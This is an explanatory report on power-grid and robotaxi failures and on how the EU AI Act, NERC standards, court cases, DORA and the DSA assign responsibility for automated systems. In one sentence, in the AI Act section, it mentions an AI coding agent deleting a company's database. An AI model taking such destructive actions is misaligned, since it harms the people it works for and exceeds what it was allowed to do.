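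Over the next five minutes, many important lines tripped because zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays with similar settings, reacted to overloads as if they were faults. Each trip moved power onto other lines and lowered the impedance that their relays measured. As lines from the west tripped, power for Michigan and northern Ohio surged through New York and Ontario, around the other side of Lake Erie. Relays then disconnected lines on that route too. The cascade was far too fast for operators to stop.

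Most generators shut down late in the sequence. Only 29 tripped before Ohio separated from Pennsylvania at 16:10:38, another 50 in the next seven seconds, and 431 after the Northeast had broken away. Some shut down sooner than they needed to because their relays were set to trip at 90% of normal voltage or higher. The Task Force saw no reason for a threshold above 80%.

Relays on several long lines in Pennsylvania also limited the blackout by tripping quickly and separating the failing area from the grid to the south and west, most of which kept its power. Generators that disconnected in time avoided damage and could help restore supply.

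### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power, and a small part of south-west France was briefly disturbed. The blackout began with voltage that was too high, whereas low voltage had helped to spread the 2003 blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, calls the event the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

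A grid carries *reactive power* as well as the power that does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth as equipment builds up and releases electric and magnetic fields. Supplying it raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line supplies reactive power when it carries little current, which tends to raise the voltage.

The panel's briefing slides, published as ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), show the first significant voltage variations at 10:30. Operators then faced oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between distant parts of the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol that damped the swings. It also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond its permitted range.

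Spain could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Faster automatic switching might have helped, so too little automation may have been part of Spain's problem.

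Many wind and solar plants could not help control the voltage, because they kept their reactive power at a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 units when its output falls to 50 MW, even if the voltage is already too high. Conventional power stations had to follow a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but some did not. The rules did not specify how these stations should respond to rapid changes, and a plant that missed its target faced no financial consequence.

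The collapse took less than half a minute:

1. At 12:32:57, a generator's transformer tripped, and the grid lost 355 MW of wind and solar power in Granada.
2. At 12:33:16, it lost 727 MW of solar power in Badajoz.
3. At 12:33:17, it lost another 928 MW of wind and solar power in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres.
4. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of continental Europe.
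5. At 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected.

The first three events removed about 2,000 MW. The plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Small installations, including household solar panels, also disconnected.

Both countries' emergency systems then disconnected customers automatically, as designed. Cutting demand normally helps when generation is short, and doing so in time could have prevented the 2003 cascade. It could not stop the blackout in Spain, because it lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, which makes high voltage worse.

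ENTSO-E recommends better voltage control by generators, closer monitoring of oscillations, and protection settings that take account of the whole grid. It also calls for emergency systems that can respond to rapid voltage changes, and more testing of power stations' ability to restart without outside power, known as *black start* capability. Digital Substation reports that these tests should be done every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulators or protection. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* says the experts believe the necessary technology already exists.

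### Protection that suits one plant but not the grid

A plant's owner chooses protection settings mainly to prevent damage to that plant. Suppose the voltage is 437 kilovolts (kV) and five plants are absorbing reactive power, so losing any one of them raises the voltage by 2 kV. The plants are set to disconnect at 438, 440, 442, 444 and 446 kV. If switching off a nearby load adds 1 kV, the first plant disconnects. That raises the voltage to 440 kV, the second plant disconnects, and the sequence continues until all five are gone, even though each device has worked as its owner intended.

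If the third plant could tolerate 450 kV, the voltage would stop at 442 kV and the last three plants would stay connected. The third plant's owner would bear the extra risk of damage, while much of the benefit would go to the other owners and their customers. Owners therefore have little reason to choose higher voltage limits unless a rule or payment gives them one.

The gap between the highest voltage allowed in normal operation and the voltage at which a plant disconnects matters as much as the disconnection setting itself. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its main transmission lines, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. A plant that disconnects at 440 kV would have a margin of 5 kV above the Spanish limit and 20 kV above the Portuguese one.

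Some of the Spanish disconnections were incorrect even for the individual plant. The European panel found that many protection settings did not meet the applicable requirements, while others did not suit the grid's needs. Enforcement could correct the settings that broke the rules, but the rules may have to change to correct the others.

The order in which customers and generators disconnect also needs coordination. In North America, automatic schemes start to disconnect customers when the frequency falls to about 59.3 cycles per second, and generators should stay connected until it reaches 57.5. In 2003 some generators disconnected too early, which left less power for the remaining customers. An assurance case for a generator's protection should therefore examine how disconnecting the generator affects the grid, as well as whether the generator's equipment survives.

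### Who is responsible for the Spanish blackout

The Spanish government and Red Eléctrica, the transmission grid operator, blame generating companies for failing to control the voltage as the rules required. In September 2026 Joan Groizard, the secretary of state for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry that the rules had been clear but companies had to follow them. El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026) reports that he also cleared the CNMC, Spain's markets and competition regulator, of blame.

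The CNMC took almost five years to approve a rule that lets renewable plants control voltage. Groizard attributed the delay to opposition from companies with a financial interest. He conceded that nobody had treated the rule as very urgent or imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole system.

The European panel states that its report does not assign liability, which it leaves to national authorities, although El Periódico lists the panel among those who hold the generators responsible. In their defence, the generators could also cite several causes on the panel's list. Red Eléctrica's reactors had to be switched manually, the permitted voltage was close to the level at which plants disconnect, and the rules required little of renewable plants.

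The CNMC has opened proceedings against both sides. According to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026), only three cases involve alleged infringements classed as very serious, including those against Redeia, which owns Red Eléctrica, and the power company Iberdrola. By 3 December 2026 the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements, and was preparing to notify the companies. Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the potential fines at 558 million euros.

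These first fines will not settle who was mainly responsible. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and will leave Red Eléctrica's until last. Companies can also cite the CNMC's own slow rule-making in their defence, which puts it in an awkward position as judge.

González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that the regulator, the CNMC, has separately criticised how Red Eléctrica prepared for a restart. The CNMC wants the operator to exercise more control over the power stations that restore supply, and warns that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process.

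Consumers will pay the cost of restarting the grid, which the CNMC set at 38.7 million euros in August 2026 and decided to spread over a year of future electricity bills, according to El Español's *La CNMC fija los costes de reactivar el sistema eléctrico* (2026). The charge will be about 0.12 euros per megawatt-hour, or roughly 36 cents for a household that uses 3 megawatt-hours a year. Red Eléctrica has run the grid more cautiously since the blackout to prevent another one, and it puts the cost of doing so at 783 million euros, about 20 times the cost of the restart.

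### Dark signals and driverless taxis in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the company's customers there. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) reports that the outage began at about 1:09 PM and that around 21,000 customers still had no power on Sunday morning.

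Traffic signals went dark at major junctions. A conflict monitor, which prevents conflicting greens, cannot light a lamp without electricity. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo taxis that stopped abruptly before a junction with their hazard lights flashing, and others that stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*.

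Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. According to Waymo, Smart Cities Dive reports, the blackout produced more of these requests than the company could handle. As the outage continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups.

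Waymo also says its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). This figure presumably counts each time a car crossed a junction, because San Francisco has far fewer junctions with signals. It suggests the cars could often cope with a dark signal, but it does not show how many waited for an answer or for how long.

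A confirmation check is sensible when one car meets a broken signal, but staff may not keep up when hundreds of cars request one at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer 150 requests an hour and the cars normally send 30. If a blackout raises this to 300 an hour, 75 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and a car that sends a request then will wait half an hour for an answer. Waiting cars may also block the road. Like a generator's protection, the check makes each machine safer but can harm the wider system when many machines use it at once.

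The power failure may also have cut the cars off from help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. One substation fire could therefore both create the need for assistance and weaken the connection used to provide it. Hiring more staff would shorten the queue but would not help a car without a connection.

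Waymo announced a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power failures. If the cars ask for fewer checks, staff will face a smaller surge of requests, but the cars will also cross more junctions without a human check. Waymo could test this trade-off by simulating a citywide blackout with limited staff and poor mobile coverage. Testing one car at one dark signal would not show what happens when many cars request checks at once. The city could reduce the need for these checks by fitting backup batteries to signals at important junctions.

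### What investigators could obtain

| Event | Main evidence | Power to obtain it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Measurements, computer logs, recorded calls, interviews, site visits | US officials could inspect premises and copy records; in Canada disclosure was voluntary | Clocks that disagreed; little information from many generator owners |
| Iberia, 2025 | Data from grid operators, distributors and generators | EU rules required an expert investigation | Late and missing Spanish data; too few synchronised measurements |
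| San Francisco, 2025 | Waymo's public statement, videos by witnesses | State agencies license the service | Waymo holds the records of the requests |

Investigators of the 2003 blackout began interviewing control room staff five days after it happened. They collected more than 10,000 files and the recorded telephone calls between the control centres involved. The recordings were especially valuable because they showed what the operators knew at the time. An operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later.

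Investigators had to put more than 800 events in order, most of which happened within a few minutes. Many devices' clocks were not synchronised to a common standard, so the team had to check the times against one another. About 40 specialists then rebuilt the day in a computer model. This let them test what would have happened if FirstEnergy had acted differently, which measurements alone could not show. Many generator owners gave so little information that the Task Force doubted anyone would ever fully establish why their units shut down.

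The European panel had similar trouble with generating companies' data more than 20 years later. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that Portuguese and French data arrived on time, but several Spanish distributors and generating companies did not supply good-quality data. Some data was still missing when the panel published its first report in October 2025. According to Digital Substation, the panel also could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few synchronised instruments that record rapid changes.

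Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, which gave it some independence. Its members included staff from Red Eléctrica and the CNMC but nobody from a generating company. Generators may therefore question its judgement, although some of its findings help them.

An investigator of the San Francisco blackout would need the time of each car's request, the time of any reply and the state of the car's mobile connection. These records would show whether requests went unanswered because staff were busy or because the messages never arrived. Waymo's statement alone is not enough to establish which happened. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates both PG&E and Waymo's passenger service, so it is well placed to compare the two companies' records.

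## Laws that decide who must answer

The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout left liability to national authorities. An investigation can show which plant disconnected or which program deleted a plan, but only a law or a contract obliges someone to explain the failure, correct it or pay. The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI in many sectors, while older laws regulate grid operators, road authorities, banks and large platforms regardless of the software they use.

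### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, short of a ban, for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including recruitment, border control and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry covers AI used as a *safety component* in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* explains that lawmakers included these systems because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life.

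Content moderation is not on the list of high-risk uses, and regulators cannot add a use without formally amending the annex. Moderating content therefore does not by itself bring a classifier under the high-risk duties, even if it removes thousands of posts a day. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI built into very large platforms.

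Much of the software in the other three systems also falls outside the Act, because it isn't AI in the legal sense. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. This leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, such as those in a protection relay or an ordinary actuated signal, or Raft's election procedure. Programs like Surtrac, which search for the best schedule, are harder to classify. The 2026 amendment lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among types of AI, so at least some of these programs probably count.

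High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A system already on the market by then, including new units of the same type and model, is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A city that already runs a learned signal controller therefore has until 2030, while a private grid company could keep buying an unchanged older model indefinitely.

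### Which systems are safety components

Under the amended Act, a safety component is a part whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The main guidance, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), predates this wording. The Commission published it in May 2026, with examples for each sector, but had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission has promised one by the end of the year. Even the final version will not bind the courts. Addleshaw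 Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines.

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
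| Analysing traffic without changing any signal | No | It only provides information |
| Forecasting electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Optimising a cloud network or predicting its load | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud centre | Yes | It protects people and the building |

On this reading, the Act would cover VivaCity's learned controllers in an EU city that met the Act's other conditions. It probably wouldn't cover Google's Green Light, which suggests timings for engineers to apply.

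The Commission's reasoning about signals is open to challenge. Its related example of an intelligent traffic control system cites head-on collisions between crossing streams of traffic, but a conflict monitor already guards against conflicting greens. Under the draft, assessors should also consider any backup system that could prevent the harm, so a supplier could argue that the monitor takes its controller out of scope. The Commission also gives a better reason for including the controller, which is that gridlock can delay ambulances, and a conflict monitor does not prevent queues.

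The cloud examples leave out the kinds of automation that caused the outages and deletions described earlier. Cloud and DNS services count as critical digital infrastructure, but the Commission limits safety components to those that protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Amazon's Enactors followed fixed rules, and even a machine-learning replacement would keep a service reachable without protecting anything physical. A coding agent that deletes a company's database is probably not a safety component either. A cloud outage could endanger lives if it stopped ambulance dispatch, and the amended Act's wording on failure might cover that case, but this is unlikely because the Commission requires a direct link between the system and the harm.

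### The line between two kinds of anomaly detection

The European Commission treats AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in electricity grid data to monitor and support decisions about critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. AI that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not high-risk, because it only "enriches" the operator's decisions.

Suppose a program detects that the reading from one line does not fit those around it, and shows a warning. An operator checks the warning and decides whether to move load elsewhere. The program is high-risk because it supports a decision about load distribution, but it is also not high-risk because an operator checks its output. The two descriptions will often fit the same product, since any program that supports decisions needs somebody to make them.

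The operator's presence can't separate covered systems from excluded ones, because the Commission states elsewhere in the draft that human involvement doesn't change whether a use falls under Annex III. Human involvement can still help a supplier show that a system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, for which the Act allows an exemption. Timing is a more useful test, but it doesn't explain all the exclusions. One excluded example is analysis that guides future improvements, and engineers can easily distinguish an overnight study from a live alarm. But the Commission also excludes a system that warns the control room of an approaching outage in time for operators to switch loads.

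The draft excludes this warning system partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. That reasoning overlooks missed warnings, and FirstEnergy's alarm software caused harm in 2003 by failing to issue alarms. If that software had used machine learning, the draft's examples could have supported classifying it either way.

A workable test would treat a system as a safety component if operators depend on it to learn of a danger in time, as FirstEnergy's did, but not if an independent tool would still alert them when the system missed the danger or stopped without notice. This test fits the amended Act's emphasis on the consequences of failure and the draft's advice to consider backups. A utility could apply it by switching the system off in a simulator and measuring whether operators notice the problem.

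The test might reverse some of the Commission's exclusions. The draft leaves out short-term forecasts of grid imbalances, although the Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts can affect grid stability and supply. A learned controller that switches lines by itself is easier to classify, because one of the draft's safety functions is controlling infrastructure to limit physical damage. Its supplier could still try to present it as a way to cut costs.

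### Who counts as a critical entity

Under the draft, even a safety component is high-risk only if a *critical entity* uses it, meaning an organisation that an EU member state has identified as providing an essential service under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. The same traffic controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another, depending on who uses it. The road-traffic category also leaves out traffic management that isn't an essential part of a public body's work, which may exclude some small towns.

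A supplier has to classify its product before selling it, but may not know which of its customers are critical entities, because they do not have to disclose their status. The European Commission says that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk rules anyway, and that critical entities can demand compliance in their contracts without explaining why. This may work for large buyers with experienced procurement staff, but it does not help a driver or householder find out whether the rules cover the system that affects them.

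### What a covered system would need

The Act places most duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer*, which uses the system, has fewer. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists requirements that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

Risk management means identifying foreseeable dangers, reducing them and testing the result throughout the system's life. For a learned signal controller, the dangers would include a broken camera that makes an occupied lane look empty and a side road that never gets a green light. The provider could set a maximum red time and simulate camera failures. It would have to keep checking for problems after installation because traffic changes.

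Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* requires a system to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and follow its operation. For a signal controller, a useful log would contain the detector readings, the green it requested and the lights the junction showed. The Act sets detailed minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so the supplier of a signal controller must choose what to log. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if an injured person takes a year to sue.

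*Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. It also calls for them to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and be able to override or stop the system. For traffic signals, oversight would mean watching for abnormal queues and returning a junction to a fixed plan. Its effectiveness depends on the working conditions examined in experiments on supervisors.

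Providers of infrastructure AI check their own compliance, since among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside assessor. They have few agreed technical standards to check against. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published.

The public will see little of the results, because the AI Act puts infrastructure systems in national registers instead of the EU's public database. The Act also exempts them from its assessment of effects on fundamental rights. It gives people affected by many other high-risk systems a right to an explanation, but exempts infrastructure systems from this too, so a resident can't use it to find out why they always wait three minutes at a traffic light.

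Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, which include many road authorities. States also choose their supervisors, and Germany has made its Federal Network Agency the central one, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). These duties have not begun to apply, so there can be no enforcement cases under them yet.

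### Mandatory standards for North American grids

FirstEnergy broke several reliability standards in 2003, but compliance was voluntary. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005. NERC now writes them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and the owners and operators of the US transmission grid must obey them. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Canadian provinces apply NERC standards under their own laws.

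Several current standards address failures from 2003. Transmission operators must have a monitor that warns them if their alarm software fails. They must also assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, including the effect of losing a component. Under one common rule for relays, a line's protection must not trip at 150% of the line's rated current when the voltage is 85% of normal. At that point the apparent impedance is 0.85 / 1.50, or about 57% of its normal full-load value, whereas the relay on the Sammis-Star line tripped at about 76%.

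These duties do not depend on how the software works. A utility that replaced its alarm program with one based on machine learning would still need the monitor. Nobody would have to decide whether the program was AI, or whether it supported the operator's decisions or merely enriched them.

FERC used its powers after a blackout in February 2008. An engineer at Florida Power & Light had switched off both the main and the backup protection on a piece of equipment while looking for a fault. A short circuit followed, and the grid lost 22 transmission lines and about 4,300 MW of generation. In 2009 the company agreed to pay $25 million, $5 million of which went to improving its own reliability. Regulators could hold the company responsible without first proving which individual or device was most to blame.

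Federal reliability law doesn't cover local distribution, so oversight of the software that reroutes power around a fallen tree falls mainly to state regulators. The federal law also doesn't compensate customers. In New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. Courts found the utility, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent in causing the blackout, but the state's highest court later held in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) that the utility owed him no duty for the fall, because the landlord was its customer for the building's shared areas.

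### Road authorities and their signals

Road authorities usually answer to injured people in court rather than to a specialised safety regulator. The evidence often concerns how engineers chose the traffic-light timings. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), people hurt in a collision in Buffalo argued that the pause between one street's green light and the other's was too short. A jury agreed, but New York's highest court rejected the claim because city officials had studied the junction and had a reasonable basis for their decision.

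A city can be held liable for a dangerous street if it has not adequately studied how to make it safer. In 2004 a speeding driver hit a 12-year-old cyclist on a Brooklyn street that residents had complained about. New York City had considered traffic signals and asked the police to enforce the speed limit, but had not adequately studied ways to slow the traffic. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), the court upheld a verdict that put 40% of the fault on the city.

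When a traffic signal runs on a fixed plan, an engineer can show the court the formula and traffic counts used to set a yellow interval. A learned controller chooses each green light using a policy that nobody can read, so the city would have to defend the limits it set, the tests it ran and its monitoring of the results. A city without records of these would have a weak defense even if the controller had worked well.

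English law distinguishes between failing to reduce a danger and creating one. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that a council was not liable for failing to paint a warning before the crest of a hill where a driver crashed. An authority whose signals showed green in two conflicting directions would probably have created the danger, so its defence would be much weaker.

The supplier may also have to answer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A pedestrian injured by defective signal software could claim compensation from the software's maker without proving carelessness, but would normally have to show that the defect caused the injury. Neither this directive nor the court cases offer much to someone merely delayed by a signal, however.

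### Cloud suppliers, banks and service credits

Financial regulators have traditionally held a bank responsible when its technology supplier fails. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved millions of customers to a new system run by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB 48.65 million pounds in 2022. They later fined its former chief information officer 81,620 pounds for not making sure the supplier was ready.

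The EU now also directly oversees some of the technology suppliers that financial firms use. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the firms' contracts with suppliers to cover matters such as service levels, help during incidents and how to end the contract. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, inspect it and make recommendations. They designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

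A critical supplier that obstructs an inspection or withholds information may have to pay up to 1% of its average daily turnover each day for up to six months, which is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover. Rejecting a recommendation doesn't by itself lead to these payments, but the supplier must explain its refusal, and regulators can require banks to suspend their use of the service.

In Britain the Treasury designates critical suppliers, and financial regulators can then set rules for them, publicly censure them or restrict the services they provide to financial firms. The powers took effect in January 2025. When Amazon's outage that October interrupted services at Lloyds and other banks, the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers, so the powers did not apply to Amazon.

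Businesses outside finance depend mainly on their contracts. EU cybersecurity law does require large cloud providers to manage risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is at least 10 million euros or 2% of turnover, but fines go to the state and don't cover customers' losses.

Standard cloud contracts often make a credit on the bill the customer's only remedy for downtime. Suppose a database contract guarantees 99.99% availability and credits 10% of the month's bill if availability falls between 99% and 99.99%. A three-hour outage in a 31-day month reduces availability to 99.6%. A shop that pays $2,000 a month would get a $200 credit, even if it lost $50,000 in sales.

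Courts do not always let a supplier rely on these limits. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024, and Delta Air Lines sued the company for losses of about $500 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence to proceed. A small shop is unlikely to bring such a case over a $50,000 loss, because its legal costs could be higher than that.

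### Audits and fines for large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Besides giving users reasons for moderation decisions and a way to appeal them, these platforms must assess each year how their service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. The assessment must consider how the moderation system contributes to these risks, for example by removing lawful posts in one language more often than in another. The platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find.

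An independent auditor checks each year whether the platform has met these duties. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but under the DSA the auditor cannot have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit, and cannot tie its fee to the result. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't. An audit could include a random sample of removals, but the DSA doesn't set a maximum error rate.

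Under the DSA, the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the percentage in the AI Act's high-risk rules. It imposed the first DSA fine, 120 million euros, on X in December 2025. The breaches concerned the misleading design of X's blue verification badge, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. A separate inquiry into illegal content remained open. The fine shows that the Commission will enforce transparency, but reveals little about how it would judge a platform whose software removes too many harmless posts.

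### Who answers to whom

The table shows the main duties, and its last column shows where they leave a gap.

| System | Who must answer | To whom | Evidence | Penalty or remedy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in EU infrastructure, from December 2027 | Provider and deployer | National authorities | Risk assessments, technical documents, logs | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No right to an explanation; many systems fall outside |
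| US transmission grid | Owners and operators | NERC and FERC | Audits, operating records, self-reports | More than $1.5 million per violation per day | Local feeders; customers' losses |
| Traffic signals | Road authority, sometimes the supplier | An injured person, in court | Timing studies, maintenance records, logs | Damages | People who are only delayed |
| Cloud services for finance, EU and UK | Financial firm and designated supplier | Financial regulators | Contracts, incident reports, inspections | Fines for the firm; EU daily payments, or UK censure and restrictions, for the supplier | Suppliers not yet designated |
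| Cloud services for other businesses | Supplier | The customer, under the contract | Availability measurements, often the supplier's own | Usually a service credit | Lost sales and lost data |
| Very large platforms in the EU | Platform | European Commission | Risk assessments, independent audits | Up to 6% of turnover | No required level of accuracy |
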